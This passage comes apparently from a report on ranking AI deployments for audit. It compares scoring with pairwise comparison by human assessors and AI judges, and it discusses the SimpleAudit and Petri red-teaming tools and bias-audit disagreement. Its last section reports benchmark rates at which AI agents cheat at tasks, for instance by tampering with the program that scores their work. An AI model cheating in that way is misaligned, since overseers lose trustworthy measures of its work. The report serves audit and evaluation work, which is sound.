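But having one assessor score both deployments has the same benefit. Her severity raises or lowers both scores, so it doesn't affect which is higher, provided she is equally strict with both. If three assessors each score all forty deployments, differences in their severity can't change the order of the averages. At ten minutes a deployment, this takes each of them less than seven hours. Comparisons therefore need some advantage besides cancelling severity to justify the extra reading.

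### Quick tasks

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 people on each. Most of the tasks had right answers, such as people's ages or the distances between American cities. Each worker was randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two. The table uses figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which revised several of the original ones.

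| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
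| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

An error is a pair in the wrong order. Taglines and search results have no right order, so those figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other.

People were more accurate when comparing than when scoring on six of the seven tasks, though often not by much. In the first version, the largest advantage was on city distances, where the error from scoring was given as 46%. The revision reported a smaller advantage on that task.

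The difference can't be explained by some workers scoring more harshly than others, because the researchers turned scores into an order by comparing each worker's answers only with that worker's other answers. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Ties may also have contributed to the difference, since a tie between two scores counted as half an error and people who answer in round numbers produce many ties. The time saved is harder to interpret because workers who compared saw the questions in pairs, so they probably had fewer answers to give.

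A comparison also contains less information than two scores, because it doesn't show the size of the gap. Under Thurstone's model, when two deployments are almost equally risky, a judgment of which is riskier contains 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a numerical difference with the same noise. For such close pairs, comparing is better than subtracting one score from the other if the standard deviation of the comparison's noise is less than about 80% of that of the noise in the subtracted scores. When the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the judgment contains only 13% of the information in a numerical difference.

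Shah and colleagues proved more generally that, with enough judgments, which method is better depends on how noisy each one is and how widely the true values vary, but not on the number of items or judgments. However, their formula doesn't determine which method is better across a wide range of noise levels. Even in the best case, the noise in a score must have at least 80 times the variance of the noise in a comparison before the formula guarantees that comparisons are better. More usefully, they advise trying both methods on a few cases with known answers and measuring the noise.

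They also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time and checked the resulting order against the truth. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, comparisons reached 0.51 for piano notes and scores reached 0.30. For spelling mistakes, the figures were 0.28 and 0.13, and for city distances, 0.55 and 0.09. The gap for city distances is suspicious because it stayed the same in the 2015 paper even though the error rate for the scores had fallen from 46% to 20%.

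More recent experiments mostly favour comparing too. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people identified the better of two outputs more accurately by comparing them than by filling in a detailed list of criteria, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings and agreed more when they compared than when they scored, in 14 of 15 groups of judgments. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for the use of colour, perhaps because comparing helps most when the criterion is vague. "Riskier" is also a vague criterion, but a deployment's file takes much longer to take in than a painting, so the advantage may not carry over to choosing which systems to audit.

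### Examination essays

Exam boards have tested both methods on long pieces of writing, with trained judges. *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study by Holmes, Black and Morin for England's exams regulator Ofqual, used sixty answers to each of three history questions. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners ranked all sixty, guided by six or seven agreed reference answers. On average, their rankings had a correlation of 0.59 with the principal examiner's ranking. For ordinary marking it was 0.57, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

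As with the online workers, severity affects neither figure, because a strict examiner lowers all sixty marks together. Ranking therefore added little or nothing beyond cancelling out differences in severity. The test may slightly understate the accuracy of ranking, though, because the marks came from a separate exercise with six to eight examiners per question, while most of those who ranked had never marked that paper. The eight who had marked it averaged 0.66, against 0.58 for those who hadn't, but with so few people this difference too may be chance.

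The same examiners also compared answers in pairs. Holmes and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the students' marks on another history paper. For one question, a single examiner's marks had a correlation of about 0.47 with marks on the other paper, and the average of two examiners' marks reached 0.54. About 130 comparisons predicted those marks as well as one examiner did, and about 155 predicted them as well as two. The researchers estimated that matching two examiners took 12.5 minutes per answer with comparisons and up to 30 minutes with marking, but they didn't time the marking. The statistical model also began to fail below about 150 comparisons, so an exam board would want to make extra comparisons as a safety margin, which would reduce the time saved.

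Benton and Gallacher (2018) were less favourable to comparisons in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* They used the 150 English essays from Vitello and Bramley's test of adaptive pairing. Seventeen examiners had also marked these essays in the ordinary way. Benton and Gallacher checked how well each method predicted the students' results in coursework and in English literature. The adjusted marks correct for each examiner's average and spread.

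| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner's mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One examiner's mark, adjusted | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two examiners | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two examiners, adjusted | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Random comparisons, about 13 per essay | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons simulated from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
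| Average of all 17 examiners | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparisons predicted about as well as double marking but took slightly longer than triple marking would. (The marking times are rough, because they rest on examiners' recollections.)

Benton and Gallacher also simulated comparisons using examiners' marks. For each pair that a real judge had compared, they looked up one examiner's marks for the same two essays and treated the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They fitted the usual model to these simulated comparisons, and the results predicted about as well as those from real ones. Seeing two essays side by side apparently didn't improve the judgments. Having many judgments from different people helped, and so did combining them with a method that removes the effect of each person's severity.

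This result counts against an argument often made for comparative judgement, that people are naturally better at comparing things than at judging one thing alone. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* finds that the literature treats this argument superficially. However, Benton and Gallacher tested only one kind of essay, and each correlation is based on only 121 to 128 students, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

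Benton and Gallacher had also attributed much of the apparent advantage of comparisons to "fancy statistics". Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, tested this by reanalysing published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of the statistical model. Reliability and validity fell in only about a fifth of cases. The model therefore seems to matter less for comparisons than Benton and Gallacher's phrase implies, probably because a judge's severity already cancels out within each comparison. Jones's result doesn't show that comparisons beat marks, because the raw scores still came from comparisons.

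### Quick scores from several people

If much of the benefit comes from having several judges, a simpler kind of score might provide it with less work. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested "levels-only" marking, in which examiners put each essay in a broad level for content and another for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within the level. The trial had fifteen examiners and compared this method with comparing essays in pairs and ranking them in packs of ten, using a separate set of 150 essays for each method.

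| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with another essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary detailed marking | 1 | 149 | No new data | 0.60–0.64 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
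| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Three quick scores took about as long as one detailed mark and better predicted how the student did on their other essay. Ten comparisons per essay predicted this as well as the three quick scores did, but took almost twice as long. The method was slow because it needed so many comparisons, even though each was fast, at 3.65 minutes for two essays, against 3.13 minutes to assign one essay its levels.

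The packs had the highest reliability but poor predictions. The sample may be part of the reason, since ordinary marks also predicted worst for that set of essays. Reliability figures for comparisons can also be too high, as they are with adaptive pairing, and Walland and Benton warn against comparing reliability between methods. None of the differences in prediction among the three new methods was statistically significant. Three or more levels-only marks and the full set of paired comparisons each predicted significantly better than one detailed mark.

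Three quick scores for each of forty deployments, at ten minutes each, would take the agency 20 hours. Ten comparisons per deployment, at fifteen minutes each, would take 50 hours. If deployments are like essays, the agency would do better to start with scores and save comparisons for the deployments near the cut-off.

### Scores on distorted scales

Some assessors differ in how they use the scale as well as in severity. One may use only the numbers from 6 to 10, and another may treat the step from 2 to 3 as enormous. A common response is to keep only the order of each assessor's scores. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that this throws away useful information, even if all we know about the distortions is that each assessor gives higher numbers to riskier systems.

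An agency has two assessors each score one of two deployments, assigned at random. The first assessor tends to score high and would give the riskier deployment 9 and the safer one 7. The second would give them 3 and 2. If the agency picks the deployment with the higher score, it always picks the one the first assessor scored, so it is right half the time. Asking the assessors to rank the deployments wouldn't help either, because neither has seen both.

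The size of the gap between the two scores still helps. When the alarmist gets the riskier deployment, the scores are 9 and 2, a gap of 7. When she gets the safer one, they are 7 and 3, a gap of 4. The higher score belongs to the riskier deployment only in the first case, so the agency should trust the higher score more when the gap is large.

Wang and Shah's rule does this by making a random choice that favors the higher score. It picks the deployment with that score with probability (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* could be the gap between the scores divided by one plus the gap. The probability is 0.94 for a gap of 7 and 0.90 for a gap of 4. The higher score is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so the rule is right 94% of the time in the first and 10% in the second, an average of about 52%. The same argument works for any two increasing scales. Sometimes the higher score is right whichever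 assessor gets which deployment, and then the rule does better. Wang and Shah also proved that no rule without randomness is guaranteed to beat guessing in every case.

A gain of two percentage points is small, and the rule performs badly when assessors use their scales well. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, it was right about 54% of the time when one reviewer was biased. When both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, it was right only a little over 60% of the time, although choosing the higher score would always have been right. An agency probably shouldn't choose its audits by lottery, which would be hard to defend to a company selected for one.

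The proof undermines the claim that only the order of scores can be trusted. But it assumes that a judge's scores imply the same order as her comparisons would, and the online workers' answers showed that this assumption can fail. Wang and Shah acknowledge this. They had in mind careful work such as reviewing scientific papers, not quick online tasks in which comparisons may be easier and less noisy.

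Their paper also contains a warning about correcting scores for severity. John Langford, programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, found such corrections "significantly harmful". Benton and Gallacher found them helpful, but their examiners had each marked 150 essays, while a conference reviewer usually sees only a handful of papers. Nobody can tell from so few papers whether a reviewer is harsh or happened to get bad ones. The same problem arises with an assessor who scores five deployments.

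### Tests on risk

There is much less evidence about people comparing risks. Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg (2017), in *Assessing Information Security Risks using Pairwise Weighting*, asked ten researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency to judge 105 possible security incidents, such as an employee handing secret documents to a foreign state. In one session, they scored each incident's probability and severity (the harm it would do). In another, at least a week apart, they compared each incident with the next one on the list and stated how many times more probable or severe it was, up to nine times.

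The researchers did better when they scored than when they compared. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, they reached 0.91 for severity when scoring and 0.42 when comparing. For probability, they reached 0.86 when scoring and 0.81 when comparing, a difference that could be chance. Comparing also took about 16 minutes longer and felt like more work.

This result counts against this design more than against comparisons in general. Each incident was compared only with its neighbours, so the ratio between the first and the last depended on 104 judgments multiplied together. If each judgment is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction, that ratio is typically off by a factor of about 60. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the worst-case squared error of a chain like this grows at least as fast as the cube of the number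 of items, but only as fast as the square if the comparisons are spread over all pairs. Crompvoets and colleagues also began with a chain, but added random pairs.

Karlzén and colleagues asked "How many times more severe?", which is a harder question than "Which is more severe?", so the extra time and effort may not apply to the agency's procedure. Nobody knew the true probabilities, so the study could measure whether the researchers agreed but not whether they were right.

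Asking for ratios can work in other settings. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons*, judges say which of two outcomes is more likely and by how much, and a formula turns their answers into probabilities. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes earlier research in which this approach had an advantage over asking for probabilities directly. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and the first is twice as likely as the second and six times as likely as the third, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The agency can't calculate probabilities this way for its forty deployments, because any number of them could be faulty. Their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, so the ratios don't determine the shared risk level.

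People also seem to have trouble combining probability and harm. Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues (2016) examined how ratings of risk depend on ratings of probability and severity in *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*. A simple sum of the two ratings explained 54% or 38% of the variation in rated risk, depending on how they measured risk. Including the product as well explained only another 1.5 or 2.4 percentage points. An assessor who says which deployment has the higher expected harm may therefore be doing something closer to adding probability and severity than multiplying them. If harms differ a lot, the agency should probably ask about probability and harm separately and multiply them itself.

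### How far essays resemble AI deployments

Essays and deployment files both take time to read, have strengths and weaknesses that no single number captures, and leave room for experts to disagree. The essay studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how severity works and how much a second or third judge helps, but a much weaker guide to how accurate the agency's assessors will be.

An essay contains everything the examiner is supposed to judge, but the file on a deployment may leave out the deployment's most serious fault, and the company that wrote much of the file wants the deployment to look safe. Examiners have also marked hundreds of answers to similar questions, while an assessor may never have seen another coding agent with access to a bank's servers.

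Deployments also differ in ways that essays on the same question don't. A comparison between the coding agent and the hospital assistant may depend on which industry the assessor knows better, and comparing doesn't remove that bias. On the other hand, fault probabilities may range from one in ten thousand to one in three. Assessors might easily order two deployments at opposite ends of that range but have trouble placing both on a scale from 1 to 10, which would favour comparing more than the essay results suggest.

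The essay studies also measure accuracy over the whole ranking, from best essay to worst, but the agency mainly needs the faulty deployments to be in the top eight.

The agency could follow Shah and colleagues' advice and test both methods on deployments it has already audited. Suppose it has twenty, five of which had serious faults. It could give the pre-audit files to assessors who don't know the results, and ask half the assessors to compare the deployments and the other half to score them, with the same total reading time for each group. Five faulty deployments are too few to detect a small difference between the methods, but if one group puts four of them near the top and the other puts only one there, that result is a better reason to choose a method than any study of essays.

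## How accurate AI judges and audit tools are at ranking and at scoring

The agency's assessors would need about 200 hours to make 800 comparisons among forty deployments. An AI model can process the same files far faster, so people increasingly leave the first sorting to an *AI judge*, a model prompted to score or compare things.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A Norwegian public agency wants a language model to advise people on public services, and must find out which candidate is safest in Norwegian and under Norwegian rules. Nobody has published a suitable set of test questions with agreed answers. The agency may have to keep its data on its own computers, and it must repeat the test whenever a model, its instructions or its safeguards change. A small team would struggle to do all this by hand.

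### Comparing two systems and subtracting two scores

"Comparative" can refer to two methods that people easily confuse. An agency can show an AI judge the files on two deployments and ask which is riskier, or it can have the judge score each deployment on its own and then subtract one score from the other. If the judge gives the coding agent 8 out of 10 and the airline assistant 5, the difference is 3.

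An AI judge's severity, like a human assessor's, cancels out when you subtract one deployment's score from the other's, provided it is the same for both. But a judge that gives everything alarming an 8 would give the coding agent and the hospital assistant the same score, so the scores wouldn't show which to audit first. A judge that sees both files at once has to pick one. Evidence that one method ranks accurately is therefore not evidence that the other does.

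### Where direct comparison helps

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on replies to Reddit posts asking for advice. They wanted to measure how comforting or challenging a reply was, and how far it respected the facts and the person's own choices. Two AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, assessed how closely six AI-written replies to each of 300 posts matched a human reply in these respects. In one version, the judges scored the AI's reply and the human's separately, and the researchers calculated the distance between the scores. In the other, they compared the two replies directly.

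The researchers then measured how well each AI reply did relative to the other five. The two judges' figures had a correlation of 0.71 when they compared replies and 0.36 when they scored them separately. The judges agreed on which of two replies came closer in 88% of pairs when comparing and 75% when scoring.

Averaging several answers makes a judge more reliable, and a standard formula gives the number needed to reach a given reliability. To reach 0.8, Kumar and colleagues would need about 1.6 judge calls per reply with comparisons and about seven with separate scores. Comparisons would need about three calls per reply if each one were run twice, once for each order of the replies.

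Accuracy improved much less than agreement did, which can happen when AI judges make the same mistakes. Comparisons matched the human majority's ranking 73% of the time, and separate scores matched it 63–69% of the time.

The advantage of comparisons also depends on the question. When the judges scored the general quality of advice, separate scores already had correlations of 0.59 among replies from one model and 0.78 between models. It is unclear whether judging risk is more like judging quality or more like judging the subtler properties that needed comparisons. An agency could find out by having two AI judges assess a dozen deployments, once with separate scores and once with comparisons.

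An agency also picks from the top of its list, where a judge's mistakes tend to collect. Kumar and colleagues had Gemma choose the best of 64 replies to a post, then had Qwen score the same choices. The improvement in closeness to the human reply was only 28% as large on Qwen's scores as on Gemma's, and the improvement in quality was 56% as large. The gap widened as the number of candidates grew. If one judge picks the eight riskiest deployments out of forty, some will be there only because that judge overrated their risk. A second judge assessing the top fifteen or so would catch some of these errors.

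### Bunched scores

Language models asked for a score tend to repeat the same few numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked five open models from 2024 to score political texts from 1 to 9. One, Llama 3.3, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Scores from different models also clustered around different numbers. When the models scored survey answers for fear of immigration, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

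Licht and colleagues tested three alternatives. The first was to compare texts directly and use a Bradley–Terry model to turn the verdicts into an order. The second was to average the scores a language model might give, weighting each by the probability that the model picks it as its next word. If a model gives 60% to "8", 30% to "7" and 10% to "6", its plain answer is 8, but the weighted average is 7.5. If it gives another text 60% for "8" and 40% for "9", its plain answer is again 8, but the weighted average is 8.4, so the two texts are no longer tied. The third was to train a much smaller model on human comparisons.

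The table shows the rank correlation between each method's order and the human order. The first two columns are for Qwen 2.5, the largest model tested, which was given five worked examples first.

| Texts | Direct comparisons | Weighted scores | Small model trained on 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
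| Grandstanding in US congressional hearings | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Across the five models, weighted scores did about as well as comparisons or better, even though the human order came from pairwise comparisons, which might have favoured a method that also compares. Weighted scoring also needs only 40 calls for 40 deployments, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 1,560.

Many agencies won't be able to use this method with the best models, though, because companies that keep their models closed release few or none of the probabilities. When Licht and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, the probabilities it returned left out at least one of the nine numbers for more than 90% of the texts. They also had the models answer without reasoning first, because earlier work had found that reasoning can push nearly all the probability onto one number. An agency could instead ask the same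 question twenty times and average the answers, but that would cost more and wouldn't help if the model gave the same number every time.

A model can rank items accurately and still give them inaccurate scores. On the campaign advertisements, Llama 3.3 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking and Qwen 2.5 had 0.92, but Llama's typical error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.17 for Qwen. An agency could use either model if it only wants to find the eight riskiest deployments, but it should avoid Llama's scores if it plans to multiply them by harm.

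### Which file comes first

AI judges often favour an item because they see it first, or because they see it second. Suppose a judge gives a 70% probability that the coding agent is riskier than the hospital assistant when it reads the coding agent's file first, but only 40% when it reads the hospital assistant's file first. If an agency asked only once, the order of the files would determine which system it ranked as riskier.

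*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025) describes two remedies for this *position bias*. The simpler one is to ask in both orders and average, which gives 55% in the example but doubles the number of calls. The other adds a "home advantage" to the Bradley–Terry model, as sports analysts do for the team playing at home. The model estimates this single number from all the comparisons together, so one call per pair can be enough. In the example, the log odds are 0.85 in one order and −0.41 in the other. A gap of 0.22 between the risk scores and a home advantage of 0.63 would explain both. This remedy assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair, which may not be true when some files are much longer than others.

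Fathullah and Gales also found a better way to choose which pairs to compare, which is to pick the pair most likely to be in the wrong order given the scores so far. They tested this rule on sets of sixteen machine-written summaries, which give 240 possible comparisons, counting both orders of each pair. To reach 90% of its full accuracy at judging coherence, a small judge called Flan-T5 needed about 83 comparisons under an older rule and about 28 under the new one. They measured accuracy against human ratings, so this gain doesn't come from the inflated reliability that adaptive pairing can produce.

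Scores and comparisons can also be combined. Fathullah and Gales turned the judge's 1-to-10 score for each summary into a bell curve, wide if the judge's probabilities were spread over many numbers and narrow if they were concentrated on one. They then found the positions that best fitted both the curves and the comparisons. Average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.423 to 0.432. Replacing Flan-T5 with a larger judge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, raised it to 0.520 with comparisons alone. An agency with money for only one improvement should probably buy a better judge.

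### SimpleAudit

SimpleAudit is a free tool that Gautam and colleagues built for agencies like the Norwegian one. It gives AI models three roles. The *target* is the model under test. The *auditor* plays a user and tries to draw out unsafe answers over several turns of conversation. The *judge* reads the conversation and grades it from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. (Despite the name, this is closer to the light tests that might come before an audit than to an audit that takes weeks.)

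The tool averages the grades over a fixed set of scenarios and converts the average to a score out of 100. It also reports the *critical rate*, the share of scenarios graded 0, because an average can hide severe failures. A model graded 4, 4, 4 and 0 scores 75, the same as a model graded 3 on all four scenarios, although only the first failed badly.

Without agreed answers, nobody can check whether the scores are correct. Gautam and colleagues instead check whether the scores respond to a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the target, and stay stable across repeated tests.

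The known difference was between ordinary Qwen models of three sizes and versions of them with their refusals removed. With reliable auditors and judges, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.89 and 1.00. In the best set-up, with ten runs of each version, the scores overlapped for only one of the three sizes. This is an easy test, and a tool that passes it may still fail to separate two ordinary products.

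The next check measured how much the target, auditor and judge each contributed to variation in the scores. The target's share was 0.52, the auditor's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. Each share is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation none of the three explains. The shares add up to more than 1 because each calculation leaves out the other two factors. If the effects don't overlap, the target accounts for about 38% of all the variation, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%, with the rest unexplained. The target matters most, but if an agency tested half its deployments with one auditor and half with another, its ranking would partly reflect differences between the auditors.

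For ordinary models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. If runs vary independently, the average of a fresh set of ten would typically be about 2.8 points from the model's true average, which is precise enough to detect a ten-point difference between two models but not a two-point difference. The average of nine runs was typically only 0.9 points from the average of ten, but this makes the scores look more stable than they are, because the nine runs were among the ten.

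### Weak judges and strong auditors

A judge can rank systems correctly and still miss severe failures. Gautam and colleagues counted how often smaller judges gave a mild grade or a pass to conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-5, the reference judge, had found a severe failure. The weakest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so in 44% of cases. The two largest local judges did so in about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so in 4% when it graded the same conversations again. These figures measure disagreement with GPT-5, which can also be wrong.

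When the better judges disagreed, it was usually by one step on the scale and rarely about whether a failure was severe. Subtracting one target's score from another's removes much of this disagreement, but not the auditor's influence, because different auditors ask the target different questions.

A stronger auditor isn't always better for ranking. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the scores of all the ordinary models dropped to nearly the same level. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend an auditor of roughly the same ability as the targets. This recommendation is awkward for a regulator because real attackers may use the strongest model they can get. The agency could rank its deployments with a moderately capable auditor and then use a strong one on those near the top.

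Gautam and colleagues applied the same checks to Petri, a tool from Anthropic that looks for unexpected behaviour and rates it on 38 scales, and found that some scales failed. The scale for "concerning" behaviour passed all three checks. The scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour gave stable results that depended mainly on the target, but it did little better than chance at separating ordinary models from those without refusals, except at the smallest model size. It apparently measured how capable a model was. Ratings of "admirable" behaviour depended at least as much on the judge as on the target. Thirteen of the scales never registered anything in these tests.

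### A choice between two Norwegian candidates

Gautam and colleagues then used SimpleAudit to compare two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios with ten runs each. The table gives the results for the largest versions, which have 27 billion parameters. A positive difference in score or a negative difference in critical rate favours Borealis.

| Scenarios | Difference in score (points) | Difference in critical rate (percentage points) |
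|---|---|---|
| All | +6.0 | −7.5 |
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis is safer overall by both measures. On the language scenarios, it has a slightly better average but more critical failures, so which model is safer there depends on the measure. An agency whose users would mostly bring problems of that kind might reasonably choose Gemma. Chance could explain these small differences, but Borealis also had more critical failures on these scenarios in the 12-billion-parameter and smallest versions.

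A ranking would also not show how poor both candidates were. Borealis scored 43.7 out of 100 and failed critically in 15.3% of cases, while Gemma scored 37.6 and failed critically in 22.8%. An agency that saw only the ranking might buy Borealis when it should buy neither.

The choice of scenarios also affects how far apart two models score. In another experiment, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 led Gemma 3 at the same size by 62 points on English scenarios and by 16 on Norwegian ones. The judge was also a Qwen model, and AI judges tend to favour their own output, so some of Qwen's lead may be due to bias.

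### Ten bias tests and ten rankings

Each of these results comes from a single tool. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares several tools' assessments of the same models. The comparison affects real decisions because New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and buyers increasingly ask which model scores best.

The researchers rebuilt ten tests of gender bias about occupations and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large. One test had the models invent people with various jobs, another had them work out whom a pronoun referred to, and a third made them choose between equally qualified candidates. Eight tests detected bias, and the other two found almost none because the models had largely learned to answer "unknown" or "equal" to direct questions about stereotypes.

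The eight tests did not agree on which models were more biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *W* was 0.07, and random rankings would agree at least that closely 83% of the time (*p* = 0.83). Claude Sonnet 4 dropped out because it refused to choose between the candidates. With eight tests and the nine remaining models, *W* had to exceed 0.23 to be significant. The result therefore rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

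One explanation is that the models were too similar to rank. To test this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Some tests then became more consistent. For example, the reliability of the test with invented people rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But agreement between tests stayed low. *W* was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, and neither value was significant. Only two of the six tests in this comparison rated the weaker group as more biased.

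Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. Their experiment with weaker models supports this less firmly than it seems to, because noise limits how well two tests can agree even if they measure exactly the same thing. In that case, the correlation between them should be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This limit is about 0.21 for the test with invented people and another test, BiasLab, which had a reliability of 0.11. Adding the weaker models raises the limit only to about 0.40.

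The direction of the bias, which changed with the task, is better evidence. Models leaned towards male stereotypes when they wrote freely or resolved pronouns, but favoured women when they had to choose a candidate. The split was similar for social class, where the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions but leaned slightly towards the usual stereotypes when they invented people. Of the ten models, Mistral Large had the most male-stereotyped results on two of the gender tests and the most female-favouring results on two others.

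Asking for comparisons can cancel out a judge's severity, but it can't reconcile a test that measures what a model writes by default with one that measures what it chooses under pressure. Longer tests can't reconcile them either, though they do reduce noise. Guey and colleagues estimate that, to rank such similar models reliably, the test with invented people would need about 248 questions instead of 40, and BiasLab would need about 1,000 instead of 32.

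To rank forty deployments, the agency should therefore apply one test, or one fixed combination of tests, to all of them. If two tools give different orders, the agency should find out what each one measures before averaging them. Averaging a test for leaked data with a test for harmful advice could give a deployment that is mediocre on both a higher audit priority than one that leaks everything.

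### The right order at the wrong level

Sometimes a tool ranks AI systems correctly but misjudges the amount of risk. *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems that write programs for designing machine parts. When an engineer edits such a design, for instance by making a hole wider, the rest of the part should stay correct. An automated judge applied a fixed series of geometric checks to decide whether each edited part had failed. Two experts then reviewed 800 of the results.

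| System | Failure rate, experts | Failure rate, automated judge | Share of failures the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 9.09% | 9.57% | 100% |
| S2 | 21.51% | 21.51% | 100% |
| S3 | 32.61% | 31.88% | 97.7% |
| S4 | 40.60% | 38.63% | 95.2% |
| S5 | 48.25% | 44.60% | 92.4% |

The judge ranked the five systems exactly as the experts did, but it underestimated the risk of the worst two by 1.97 and 3.65 percentage points. It missed more failures as the systems got riskier. The rankings still matched because neighbouring systems were at least seven points apart. The judge could easily have reversed the order of two deployments only two points apart. A judge like this one also scores the riskiest systems too close together, and those are the systems an agency most needs to tell apart.

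Yang and colleagues mainly studied how to spend a fixed testing budget. Checking all sixteen edits of each design instead of four leaves less money for new designs. For S1, this raised the squared error of the estimated failure rate by 69%, because results varied little from one edit to the next. For S4, it cut the squared error by 58%, because designs were costly to generate and often survived some edits but not others. An agency that runs light tests on forty deployments must likewise choose between testing many different tasks and testing many variations of a few.

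A formula can also rank deployments from a description, before anyone tests them. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard inventory of what an AI agent may do, including its tools, memory, passwords and the actions that need human approval. A formula then turns the inventory into a score out of 100. Unlike training compute, this score can differ between deployments of the same model.

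They scored thirteen open-source agents with this formula and with a second that used different weights. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.73, but the formulas put an agent in the same risk category, out of five, only 46% of the time. Two agencies using different formulas would therefore broadly agree on which agents to look at first but disagree about which ones count as "high" risk.

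Neither figure measures accuracy, because Dutta and Moharir compared the formulas with each other and not with any record of faults. Both formulas also use the same inventories, so a danger left out of the inventories would be missing from both scores. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to set priorities and notice changes, but not to certify that an agent is safe. Their software identified all 33 changes they deliberately made to the inventories, such as a new tool or a removed approval step, so an agency could use it to decide when to re-rank a deployment, provided that companies declare such changes.

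## Finding a risk level that all the systems share

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. The figures come from one of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. This benchmark averages each of twenty models' cheating rates over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The last column of the table shows what some of the rates would be if every model cheated a tenth as often.

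| Model | Cheating rate | A tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.80% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1.86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5.09% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6.28% |

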